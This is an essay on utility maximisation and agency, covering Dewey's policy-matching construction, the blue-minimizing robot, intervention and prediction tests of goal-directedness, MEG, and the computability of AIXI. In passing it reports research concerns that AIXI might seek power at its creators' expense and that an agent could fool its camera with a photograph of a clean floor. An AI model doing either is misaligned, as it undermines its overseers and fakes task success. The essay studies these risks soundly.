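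Requiring the utility function to be computable therefore rules out some goals but no deterministic computable agent. The policy-matching function can be adapted to an agent that acts for ever by deducting $1/2^k$ for a mismatch at step $k$. Mismatches after step $n$ lower the score by at most $1/2^n$ in total, so a program can calculate the score to any accuracy from a long enough initial part of the history. Only the agent's own behaviour scores 0, the maximum. Complete worlds contain the agent's actions and observations, so a computable function of worlds can assign the same scores.

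### Caring about histories

Preferences about histories are still legitimate. A climber may want to reach a summit on foot rather than by helicopter, and a defendant may care whether the trial was fair even if the verdict would have been the same. The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two. Assigning utilities only to "apple" and "nothing" cannot fit both choices, but assigning them to "taking the last apple", "taking one of several" and "nothing" can, and it also describes the guest's reasons better.

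The cyclic chooser could use the same defence. Perhaps A, B and C are seats at a table, and each is rude to take in certain company. We can't tell from the three choices whether there is such a reason or whether we have just relabelled the options until a utility function fit. If we can always relabel, no choice could count against the claim that the agent maximises utility. This seems to me the strongest point against an unrestricted domain.

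The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would keep the wide domain and the simple rule of maximising expected utility, and constrain the utility function. He reports that Mongin and Baccelli, in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (2020), think it would be "utterly unpractical" to model regret this way. He allows that they may be right for some purposes, where it could be more convenient to define utility over material goods only and change the rule.

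The regret numbers from earlier suggest that a constrained utility function can rule out some choices, at least in a simple case. The numbers came from two choices but can be used to predict others. Offered a certain million or a 90% chance of £5 million, the person should take the million, because the gamble scores 1.08 − 0.2 = 0.88. If the million is only 95% likely, the regret penalty for refusing a certain million no longer applies, so the gamble scores 1.08 against 0.95 and the person should switch. Sticking with the million would refute these numbers, even though the utility function ranges over more than money. To keep the theory, a defender would have to invent a new outcome for this case and another for the next surprise.

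The general description of computable agents has no such constraints. The utility function ranges over all histories, and whoever writes it may look at the agent's whole policy first. The description therefore fits every deterministic computable agent, so it doesn't distinguish agents that pursue something from agents that don't. The table compares it with the narrower claims.

| What the function ranges over | What it excludes |
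| --- | --- |
| Options alone | Cycles, and choices that depend on the menu |
| Lotteries over sums of money | The Allais pattern, and any other breach of the four axioms |
| Single states and actions, added up over time | "Always go in the same direction", unless the state includes a memory; equal-chance rock, paper and scissors as the only best policy |
| Complete worlds, with a computable function | Goals like Demski's button, but no deterministic computable agent |
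| Whole histories, with no restriction | No deterministic agent; random policies as the only best policy, and rankings of lotteries that break the four axioms |

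## How to tell a maximiser from a system that can merely be described as one

Tyler also defended the general description in a LessWrong argument about household machines, saying that a utility maximiser could model the actions of any computable agent, including a Roomba robot vacuum. An opponent asked to see the utility function and suggested starting with a thermostat, because it is simpler. They asked where a thermostat weighs up options of differing utility, since it just turns the heating on or off according to the temperature.

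Tyler answered that one could take the function that computes the machine's output from its state and sensor readings, use it to rank the possible outputs, and select the highest-ranked one. For a bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms, the function is fairly simple because the bend is proportional to the temperature. The opponent replied that this was only the policy-matching utility function, which fits anything, and asked for a less trivial one.

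Tyler said that Pythagoras's theorem is tautological too, and still useful. Splitting an agent into a utility function and beliefs separates the part that is fixed from the part its surroundings influence. It also shows what future the agent is steering towards, which is why people are interested in one another's motives.

A third participant had a good answer to this. Motives help us predict people because people can do so many different things. If a neighbour wants to catch the 8.15 train and her car won't start, we can expect her to call a taxi or borrow a bicycle, even if we have never seen her do either. A thermostat can only turn the heat on or off, and anyone who knows how its switch works can already predict which it will do, so a utility function adds nothing to the prediction.

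The two main participants also disagreed about the Roomba's goal. Tyler took it to be cleaning floors, because the designers wanted the Roomba to clean floors and it does. Tyler's opponent thought it essential to separate a machine's own purposes from those of its designers.

### The robot that shoots at blue

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Scott Alexander, 2011) describes an imaginary robot for which the difference between being a maximiser and being describable as one matters. The robot moves forward, sweeps its camera around, and fires a laser wherever the blue value in the camera image passes a threshold. Anyone watching would say that its goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

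If the robot is in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram, it ignores the projector and fires at the hologram to no effect, and it does the same on every visit. If someone approaches with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, the robot does nothing to stop them fitting it, and afterwards it shoots at yellow things. Alexander then adds a side module with human-level intelligence and teaches it how holograms work. The robot behaves the same way, because the program that controls the laser never uses the module's output.

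Alexander considers it overfitting to keep the goal by adding exceptions for holograms and lenses. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Perhaps a government department built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, in which case the goal was the department's.

In the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai proposed a second robot that behaves the same way but has a different program. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and gives negative utility to blue cells. This robot does compare options by expected utility, but it still fires at the hologram because its model predicts each time that the shot will work.

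Watching the robots would not tell us which is a maximiser. We could instead look inside them, change what their actions lead to, or ask whether assuming a goal predicts their behaviour better than simply describing how they react. These tests can give different answers about the same machine.

### Looking inside

The most direct test of whether a system is a maximiser is to look inside it for a mechanism that represents the options, scores them and selects the one with the best score. Wei Dai's robot passes this mechanism test and Alexander's fails it.

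The test is easy to apply to a short program but harder to apply to a system in which several parts share the work of maximising. Many reinforcement learning systems consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is a high rating from the critic, and the critic's is an accurate prediction, so neither has the reward itself as its objective. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, show that the pair can nevertheless count as a single agent that maximises reward, which examining each part separately would not reveal.

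### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls a system an agent if it would change its policy if it learned that its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water very well, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

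Their worked example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse goes where it meant to with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75\times 0.9+0.25\times 0.1=0.7$$

and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3. Now make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four. Trying to go right succeeds only 30% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese, and has had time to learn about the ice, will try to go left. A mouse with a fixed habit of going right will not.

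The same method can show what the mouse cares about for its own sake. If its chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up, it has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are utilities. They prove that the algorithm is correct under several assumptions, including that every agent present maximises expected utility after every change. The proof therefore doesn't cover agents that adapt sensibly without maximising anything.

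A thermostat fails this intervention test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will turn the cooler on when the room is cold and make the room colder. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They treat most reinforcement learning programs similarly, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy no longer adapts once training is over.

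This also seems a fair verdict on the Roomba dispute. Tyler was right that cleaning floors explains why the Roomba has its program, but it does so because its designers chose the program for that purpose. The designers could have responded to a change that the Roomba might ignore.

### Comparing predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought of agency in terms of how we explain a system. From what he called the physical stance, we predict what the system will do from its construction and the laws of physics. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do what serves its desires, given its beliefs. On this view, the intentional stance is justified when it helps us predict what the system will do.

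Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, apply this to three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A program that plays a game well is much simpler to describe by its goal. They mention the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win" takes only a few words.

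To make the comparison precise, they use Bayes' rule. One hypothesis, which they call the device, is that the system reacts to its inputs by some fixed rule, and the other is that it pursues some goal. Write $M_d$ for the probability that a mixture of possible devices gives to the observed behaviour, and $M_g$ for the probability from a mixture of possible goals. With even odds at the start,

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

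The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each of the four goals was to reach a different balloon, with an allowance for mistakes. Each device's next move depended on its last move and what was in front of it. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 10<sup>14</sup> possible rules.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 940 to one in favour of an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum 36, because the balloon was hard to reach by any simple rule. When it followed the walls, the rule "turn right at a wall" described its movement better than a goal did, even though the movement looked purposeful.

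Whether a system is judged to be an agent or a device depends on which hypotheses are compared. In one trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. With a single fixed goal, the agent hypothesis did worse than the device hypothesis, but it did overwhelmingly better once Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change occasionally.

Wider sets of hypotheses raise a more serious difficulty. If a device can be any program, one possible device contains a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device never adds more than the length of that planner to the description. Penalising devices for their computing time reduces this problem but can cause the opposite one, because the agent hypothesis is not penalised for the computation its planning requires. If every device also fits some utility function, everything may start to look like an agent. One suggested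 remedy is to penalise utility functions by twice their length, which counts against complicated ones.

Kenton and colleagues raise two further objections. A system that makes one yes-or-no choice already has a very short description, so attributing a goal to it cannot make the description shorter. And a test based only on what a system actually does may wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in this way even in principle, since a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

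### A measure of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. In their simplest example, another mouse is in the middle of three squares, this time without ice. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse sees where it is before moving. The proposed utility function gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

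To find out how well this utility function predicts the mouse, MacDermott and colleagues use a family of predictions that covers every level of competence, because a clumsy mouse that doesn't always go to the cheese might still be after it. For each expected utility that some policy could achieve, the family includes the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. For the mouse, these policies are "towards the cheese with probability $q$", for every $q$ from 0 to 1, with an expected utility of $2q-1$.

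Each prediction then gets a score, which is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's move, averaged over the mouse's behaviour. The measure takes the best score in the family and subtracts what a uniformly random guess would have scored. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid o_D)-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

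Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\Pi_U$ is the family of predictions for the utility function $U$, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions $D$. At each decision, the agent has the information $o_D$ and chooses among $n_D$ actions.

Take a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The prediction with probability $q$ scores

$$0.8\ln q+0.2\ln(1-q)$$

which is highest at $q=0.8$, where it is −0.50. A random guess scores $\ln 0.5=-0.69$, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. The near-perfect prediction $q=0.99$ would have scored −0.93, which is worse than guessing, and this is why the family has to include less competent mice.

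| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Best prediction | MEG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $q=1$ | 0.69 |
| 80% | $q=0.8$ | 0.19 |
| 50% | $q=0.5$ | 0 |
| 20% | $q=0.2$ | 0.19 |
| 0% | $q=0$ | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness as one that always runs towards it. The score reflects how well a family of models predicts the mouse's behaviour, and the family includes a model for every achievable expected utility, even the lowest. Always missing the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as always getting it. MacDermott and colleagues say the score can optionally be made negative for policies that do worse than random ones. Without that change, a high score is evidence that the cheese affects what the mouse does, but it doesn't show whether the mouse seeks or avoids the cheese.

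Every agent maximises a constant utility function, but such a function scores zero. All policies tie under it, so the family contains only the most random policy, which is also the baseline that the measure subtracts. A constant function therefore predicts an agent's behaviour no better than random guessing.

The policy-matching function is harder to exclude. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, gets the cheese half the time. No value of $q$ predicts its moves better than guessing, so its MEG for cheese is zero. But if the utility function can depend on the mouse's move, giving +1 for going left raises the MEG to 0.69, the maximum. Any deterministic policy can be given the maximum score in the same way. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards chosen variables that exclude the system's own actions. For the same reason, they say, measuring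 how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. But someone has to choose the variables, and a system that strongly pursues something they didn't think to include may get a low score.

Jørgensen and colleagues found the same problem in causal models of agents. Their models include a separate variable for each mechanism, the rule by which one part of the model responds to others. They observe that we can view any mechanism as an agent if we allow any utility function. A constant function is enough, though they say this description avoids false predictions only because its predictions are vacuous.

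They define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour also differs between at least two settings of the surrounding mechanisms, which excludes the rock. But the definition would admit a thermostat whose spring corrodes in damp air if we gave it a constant utility function, because its behaviour changes with its surroundings. So we still have to restrict which utility functions we allow.

MacDermott and colleagues also tried their measure on a grid of four rows and ten columns, with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score for reaching the goal fell towards zero. In another experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The best policy's score for reaching the goal fell again, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming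 at it. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that fitted best. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the one it was optimal for.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) derives a similar measure in a different way. The measure is the probability of getting a policy by picking a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting that policy by picking a policy at random. Suppose there are two rooms, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other, which gives four policies. If the reward depends only on the room, the best policy is to go to the better room and stay there. Two of the four policies do this, one for each room, and each is optimal half the time. Each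 has a probability of a quarter when policies are picked at random, so each scores 2. "Always stay" and "always move" are never optimal unless the rooms are equally good, and they score zero.

### A thermostat, a chess program and a table of moves

A chess program might search ahead from the current position, score the positions it could reach, and play the move that leads to the best score. If it always replies to the same sequence of moves in the same way, we could write out a table that lists its reply to every sequence it might face. With about 30 legal replies open to the opponent each turn, the table would need around 10<sup>59</sup> rows for games of 40 moves. Nobody could build it, but it would play exactly the same chess as the program.

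| | Looking inside | Changing what actions lead to | Comparing predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Fails | Fails, unless we include its designers | About even |
| Chess program | Passes | Passes, if the change reaches its rules or its scoring | The goal predicts better |
| Table of moves | Fails | Fails, unless we include whoever writes the table | The goal predicts better |

The program passes the mechanism test because its memory contains the options and their scores. The thermostat fails because it compares a temperature with a setting but does not represent what would happen if it did something else. The table also fails, because it only looks up a row.

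Suppose we change the game so that the first player to lose all their pieces wins. If we edit the program's rules and scoring to match, it will start giving its pieces away on the next move, perhaps skilfully, while the table will go on protecting its pieces. The thermostat is slightly harder to classify, because turning its dial from 18 to 22 degrees does change its behaviour to suit the new setting. But the dial only changes the temperature at which the switch operates, and no setting would make the thermostat work properly if we replaced the heater with a cooler.

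We can change a few lines of the chess program and let it find the new moves, whereas a new table needs someone, or some other program, to work out the moves first. So even if editing the program's rules counts as building a new program, just as we could write a new table, the program leaves less of the work to us. There will be cases in between, and it is not always clear whether a change informs a system or rebuilds it.

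The prediction test cannot separate the program from the table. They make the same moves, so any measure of behaviour in ordinary games gives them the same score. The test does separate both from the thermostat, at least in degree, because assuming a goal can improve predictions far more over a chess game. MEG is at most the natural logarithm of the number of available actions, summed over all decisions. That limit is 0.69 for each choice between on and off, but 3.4 for each choice among 30 chess moves, or 136 over a 40-move game.

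Treating the table as a player that wants to win is a good way to predict its moves in ordinary chess, but the predictions will be badly wrong if the rules change. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit of behavioural measures. They suggest that interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use might distinguish true goals from those that merely fit familiar situations, and that understanding a neural network's internal algorithm could be better still, if researchers can manage it.

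### Whether utilities are real

Philosophers and economists have a similar dispute about people. On one view, an agent's preferences are more basic than its utilities, which summarise them. This view relies on representation theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which show that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented by a utility function, and in some versions by probabilities too. The view is appealing partly because preferences show up in choices, while ordinary talk of how strongly someone wants something is vague.

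Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reject the inference from being describable as a maximiser to being one. They point out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller who never tires, but it doesn't follow that there is a teller inside. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now thinks that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he places a high value on her being in danger, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The representation theorem uses only his preferences, so it assigns him the same utilities as before the blow.

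Meacham and Weisberg reject the reply that nobody could be in this state because beliefs and desires necessarily show up in preferences. They argue that this is an extra assumption about psychology, which needs its own evidence, and that most of the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. This can be explained by saying that they get a special satisfaction from the first bargain. But if utility includes every impulse, bias and habit that affects a choice, then it is whatever remains of preference after removing belief, and telling people to maximise it is no longer advice.

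Meacham and Weisberg also consider weaker versions of the claim that utilities describe people. If utilities describe us only approximately, they argue, rival theories at the same level of abstraction do it better. If utilities would describe us only if our preferences satisfied the axioms, they describe people too different from us for psychologists to know much about. A third version defines utilities as the numbers the theorem supplies. Nobody can refute a definition, but Meacham and Weisberg see no reason to think that these numbers are the desires we wanted to understand. They would rather treat belief and desire as ordinary theoretical notions and let psychologists find out how belief and desire work.

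Lyle Zynda raised a related difficulty about beliefs in 2000. Suppose we measure an agent's confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so that a probability $p$ becomes $9p+1$. Each side of a fair coin then gets 5.5. These numbers are not probabilities, because they add up to 11 and certainty is 10. But if the agent subtracts 1 and divides by 9 before weighing its options, it will make the same choices as an agent that uses probabilities. Its choices fit both descriptions equally well, so we need some other reason to prefer the description in terms of probabilities.

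Kenny Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* takes probabilities and utilities as given, instead of first constructing them from preferences, and tries to justify using expected value. Its basic principle is dominance, which roughly means preferring an option that turns out better whatever happens.

With people, this is hard to settle because nobody can yet identify a desire by examining a brain. The chess program and its table are an easier case, and a fairly close parallel to Holmes before and after the blow. Their preferences over moves are identical, so they have the same utilities if utilities only summarise preferences. But if utilities are real states, only the program has them, in the lines of code that an engineer would edit to make it play for a different result.

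## Does the description support building one machine for every objective?

An engineer can make a chess program play for a different result by editing a few lines. A plug-in machine would let people do the same for any purpose, and Tyler thought the general description of agents showed how general that design is. Read as an argument for building the machine, it has four steps:

1. Every deterministic computable agent $A$ maximises some utility function $U_A$.
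2. Some machine $M$ maximises any utility function it receives.
3. Therefore $M$, given $U_A$, behaves as $A$ does.
4. Therefore building $M$ and then choosing a utility function is a good general way to make intelligent machines.

Dewey's proof establishes step 1. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 if $M$ is exact and no other behaviour ties with $A$'s for the top score. The second condition rules out constant functions, so let $U_A$ be the policy-matching function.

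How exactly the machine maximises also matters. Under $U_A$, a policy's expected utility is the probability that it acts as $A$ would from start to finish. A machine that only gets within 0.01 of the maximum may therefore depart from $A$ in situations to which it assigns a total probability of 1%. If its probabilities are wrong, those situations might come up every day.

Step 4 does not follow. Step 3 guarantees that $M$ can reproduce any agent that somebody can already specify, much as a photocopier can reproduce any page it is given. But this does not help anyone find a utility function for behaviour that nobody knows how to produce.

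The first two steps also have their quantifiers in a different order:

$$\forall A\ \exists U:\ A\text{ maximises }U\qquad\qquad\exists M\ \forall U:\ M\text{ maximises }U$$

Dewey's proof starts with an agent and constructs a utility function that the agent maximises. It doesn't show that every utility function has an agent that maximises it, let alone that a single machine $M$ could maximise them all. The claim that $M$ exists therefore needs separate support.

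### AIXI as the ideal machine

The nearest thing to $M$ that anyone has defined is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal reward maximiser. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward, and it aims for the largest total reward by the end of its life at step $m$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice at step $k$ in one line:

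$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,T(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

This formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be running the agent's world, and $T$ is a universal computer that can run any of them. The last sum covers the programs that would output the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ given the actions $a$. A program $\ell(q)$ bits long has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so simpler worlds count for more. The square brackets contain the total future reward. The alternating sums and maxima cover the future steps in order, averaging over what the agent might observe and selecting its best response.

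Suppose AIXI has one action left to take, and only two programs fit everything it has observed, one 10 bits long and the other 12. AIXI gives the shorter program four times the weight. If action A yields a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one, while action B yields 0 under the shorter and 3 under the longer, AIXI takes action A, because 4 × 1 is greater than 1 × 3.

AIXI is optimal only on average. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no other agent has a higher expected reward over all computable environments under AIXI's weights, but some agents do better in particular environments. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives choices that make AIXI misbehave drastically.

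To accept other objectives, AIXI needs something else in the square brackets. *Universal agents and utility functions* put in a utility function of the whole history. Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, objected that this function still depends only on what the agent does and observes. An agent with the objective of a clean floor might then do just as well by holding a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera, unless the function penalised every trick of that kind. Mennen's alternative moves the utility function inside the sum over programs:

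$$\sum_{q}U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Now the utility can depend on whether the floor is clean in the world that $q$ describes. This removes the incentive to fool the camera, but whoever writes $U$ has to define "floor" and "dirt" in a way that works for any program that might be running the world.

The designer also has to decide what an interrupted history is worth, because some of AIXI's programs stop producing observations partway. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 2, but each time it is taken there is an even chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. Reward at the first step is multiplied by a half, at the second by a quarter, and so on. If an ending means only that there is no further reward, always taking the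 safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3.

Wyeth and Hutter propose another reading, in which the missing part of the history is unknown and the agent assumes the worst continuation. The lowest reward in the example is 1 per step, so the risky policy is now worth 4/3 and the agent chooses it. The usual formula for rewards already determines how to treat the missing part, but a designer who uses a general utility function has to decide.

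### Why no program can be AIXI

AIXI's formula sums over the programs that reproduce its history, so applying it requires identifying those programs. Some programs run forever without printing the next observation, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. Changing the objective doesn't help, because the formula still includes the same sum over programs.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out how uncomputable AIXI is. It also gives an example in which every case has its own program but no single program handles them all. For any fixed lifetime, an optimal policy is a finite table, so some program follows it. But for at least one choice of AIXI's programming language, no single program can take the lifetime as input and return an optimal policy.

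Ties are a further obstacle. When two actions are equally good, either would do, but a program that keeps refining its estimates of them can never confirm the tie, because the estimates might still separate later. Leike and Hutter avoid this by accepting any action within a small margin of the best. With an unlimited future, they also need a different definition of expected reward, since the usual one assumes that the agent survives for ever. A program can then approach the resulting agent in the limit. If the program is stopped after running for long enough, its current answer will be close to correct, but nobody can tell how long that is.

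So no one could build the exact machine in step 2, at least if it has to be as general as AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that some algorithms approximate AIXI and are sure to improve with more computation, but remain impractical. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not directly provide a recipe for a combustion engine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* calls the model "far from being a blueprint". Scaled-down versions have learned simple games such as noughts and crosses, which shows that the idea can guide working programs, but not that one program could pursue every objective.

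### Objectives that even an ideal machine cannot maximise

Some utility functions have no best policy, even if $M$ has unlimited computing power. Mennen, like Wyeth and Hutter, uses the example of an agent that may press a button once. Pressing it at step $t$ is worth $1-1/t$, and never pressing it is worth 0. Waiting one step longer is always better (pressing is worth 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100), so an agent that takes the best-looking action at every step waits forever and gets 0.

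One remedy, which Mennen suggests, is to choose a very small margin, pick any policy whose value is within that margin of the best possible value, and stick to it. With a margin of 0.001, pressing at step 1,001 is good enough. The other remedy is to allow only continuous utility functions, which are roughly those that give two histories nearly the same score if the histories agree for long enough. Wyeth and Hutter prove that their generalised AIXI has an optimal policy for every continuous utility function. The button's utility function is not continuous, because a history in which the agent waits a million steps and then presses is worth almost 1, while one in which it waits for ever is worth 0.

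A much more ordinary objective causes a different problem. Suppose the machine will receive a bank statement in a year's time, and its utility is the balance in pounds, with no upper limit. Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* that expected utility cannot guide a choice in cases like this. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The utility depends only on what the agent observes.
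- The agent gives every computable environment some positive probability, and a program can calculate a lower limit for each of these probabilities from the environment's description.
- The utility is "computably unbounded" above, so that for any number, a program can find a finite run of observations that guarantees more utility than that.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the utility is also computably unbounded below, as it would be if the account could go into unlimited debt, the expected utility is always undefined.

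The proof uses environments that the agent's actions do not affect. For any number, there is such an environment in which the statement shows at least that balance. The sum does not converge because short programs can produce enormous numbers. A program 100 bits longer than another has a weight about 10<sup>30</sup> times smaller in AIXI's formula. But the extra 100 bits may be enough to raise the balance from 10<sup>10</sup> to a number with ten billion digits, in which case the longer program contributes far more to the sum.

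De Blanc shows that the largest number that programs up to a given length can produce eventually outgrows any computable rate at which their probabilities shrink. Infinitely many environments therefore have a probability multiplied by utility of at least 1. These environments give this utility whatever the agent does, so the sum has no finite value for any policy, and the machine cannot rank investing money carefully above burning it.

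De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem and considers a bounded utility function the simplest. Alternatively, an agent could consider fewer environments or have a utility function that no program can calculate. He also doubts his assumption that utility depends on observations, comparing such an agent to a person who cares only about their perceptions of their family and friends. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, would avoid infinities by defining AI over finite sets, on the grounds that the universe is finite. With finitely many possible actions, observations and steps, every utility function is bounded and has a best policy.

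I think these restrictions are tolerable, since a designer can cap the balance at a trillion pounds and lose nothing that matters. But "any utility function" in step 2 has to become "any utility function of a suitable kind". The policy-matching function qualifies, because it never goes above 1 and the version for agents that act for ever is continuous. So these results don't affect the copying in step 3, but they do exclude simple objectives that people might want to plug in, such as "as much money as possible".

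### What plugging in would save

If $M$ exists, someone could give it $U_A$ for an agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps. If we ignore observations to keep the count simple, a plan is a list of 20 actions. There are 10<sup>20</sup> plans, and one of them scores 1.

If $M$ can score only complete plans, it may have to try them all, which would take about 3,200 years at a billion plans a second. Shortcuts would not help much, because a plan with 19 correct actions scores 0, the same as a plan with none. If $M$ can score each step separately, it has to check at most 10 actions per step, or 200 in all. But checking each action means running $A$ to see whether $A$ would take it.

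| How to get $A$'s 20 actions | Evaluations | Runs of $A$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run $A$ directly | None | 20 |
| Give $U_A$ to $M$, which scores one step at a time | Up to 200 | Up to 200 |
| Give $U_A$ to $M$, which scores complete plans | Up to 10<sup>20</sup> | At least one per plan |

A better-written $M$ could store $A$'s answer at each step and compare all 10 actions with it, which would reduce the middle row to 20 runs. An $M$ that could analyse the program for $U_A$ could find $A$ inside it and run $A$ directly. Either way, $M$ needs at least as much computation as $A$. The designer doesn't write less code either, since the program for $U_A$ is about as long as the program for $A$.

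Objectives like the checkmate function are quite different. Hutter's example of a reward for AIXI is just as short: +1 for winning a chess game, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times. If $M$ can play well given only that reward, then $M$ performs nearly all of the computation needed to choose good moves.

Length explains only part of the difference. A list of good moves is long, but a program for finding them can be as simple as a search of the whole game tree, which, as Leike and Hutter point out, would solve chess given unlimited computation. Playing well in the few minutes that a real game allows is harder, and takes a great deal of stored knowledge, good shortcuts, or both. $M$ is useful if it already has these, because someone who knows only what checkmate is can then use it to play well. In general, plugging an objective into $M$ saves effort when the objective is much easier to state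 than to achieve.

One machine may not have good shortcuts for every objective it could be given. Leike and Hutter review what computer scientists know about planning when the planner already understands how its world works. If the planner can always see the current state, planning is manageable as long as the number of states is. If part of the state is hidden, nobody has a fast general method even for deciding whether any policy beats a given score. Genewein and colleagues caution that such limits usually concern the worst case, and that approximate methods often do well with far less computation. So a machine might handle most of the objectives people care about and still fail on some that are just as easy to write down.

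There are better reasons to want $M$ than the general description, and they would be just as good if some agents had no utility function. Wyeth and Hutter want "a modular and user-specifiable utility function" because they think AIXI might seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. A designer who could set the objective directly might avoid that. Genewein and colleagues mention results showing that most of AIXI's work could, in principle, go into prediction. Predictions about the world are useful for many objectives, so a machine that had learned to make them could reuse them when its owner changed the objective.

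### Whether the label "utility 1" does any work

In a LessWrong discussion, one of Tyler's critics denied that Dewey had shown how to turn an agent into a maximiser. According to this critic, the construction puts a copy of the agent in a box, assigns utility 1 to whatever action the copy takes, and then takes that action. The critic called the utility label "a uselessly spinning cog" because the copy has already chosen the action before the label is applied.

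Tyler first replied that any computable agent can be simulated by another computable system, and that the original agent could be discarded once the maximiser exists. The critic answered that the agent can't be discarded because it is part of the maximiser. Tyler saw no problem with that, writing that a maximiser assigns utilities to its possible actions and takes the one with the highest utility, and that Dewey's machine does this whatever it contains. When the critic repeated that the last two steps were irrelevant, Tyler replied that without them the machine would not be a utility maximiser and the proof would fail.

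They seem to have had two different programs in mind. The critic's program runs $A$, attaches a 1 to the answer and carries it out. Deleting the line that attaches the 1 does not change what the program does. The other program uses $U_A$ to score each of the 10 actions and takes the one with the highest score. If we swap the 1s and 0s in $U_A$, this program will take an action other than the one $A$ would take. Its scores affect its behaviour, so it passes the test of containing a mechanism that compares options.

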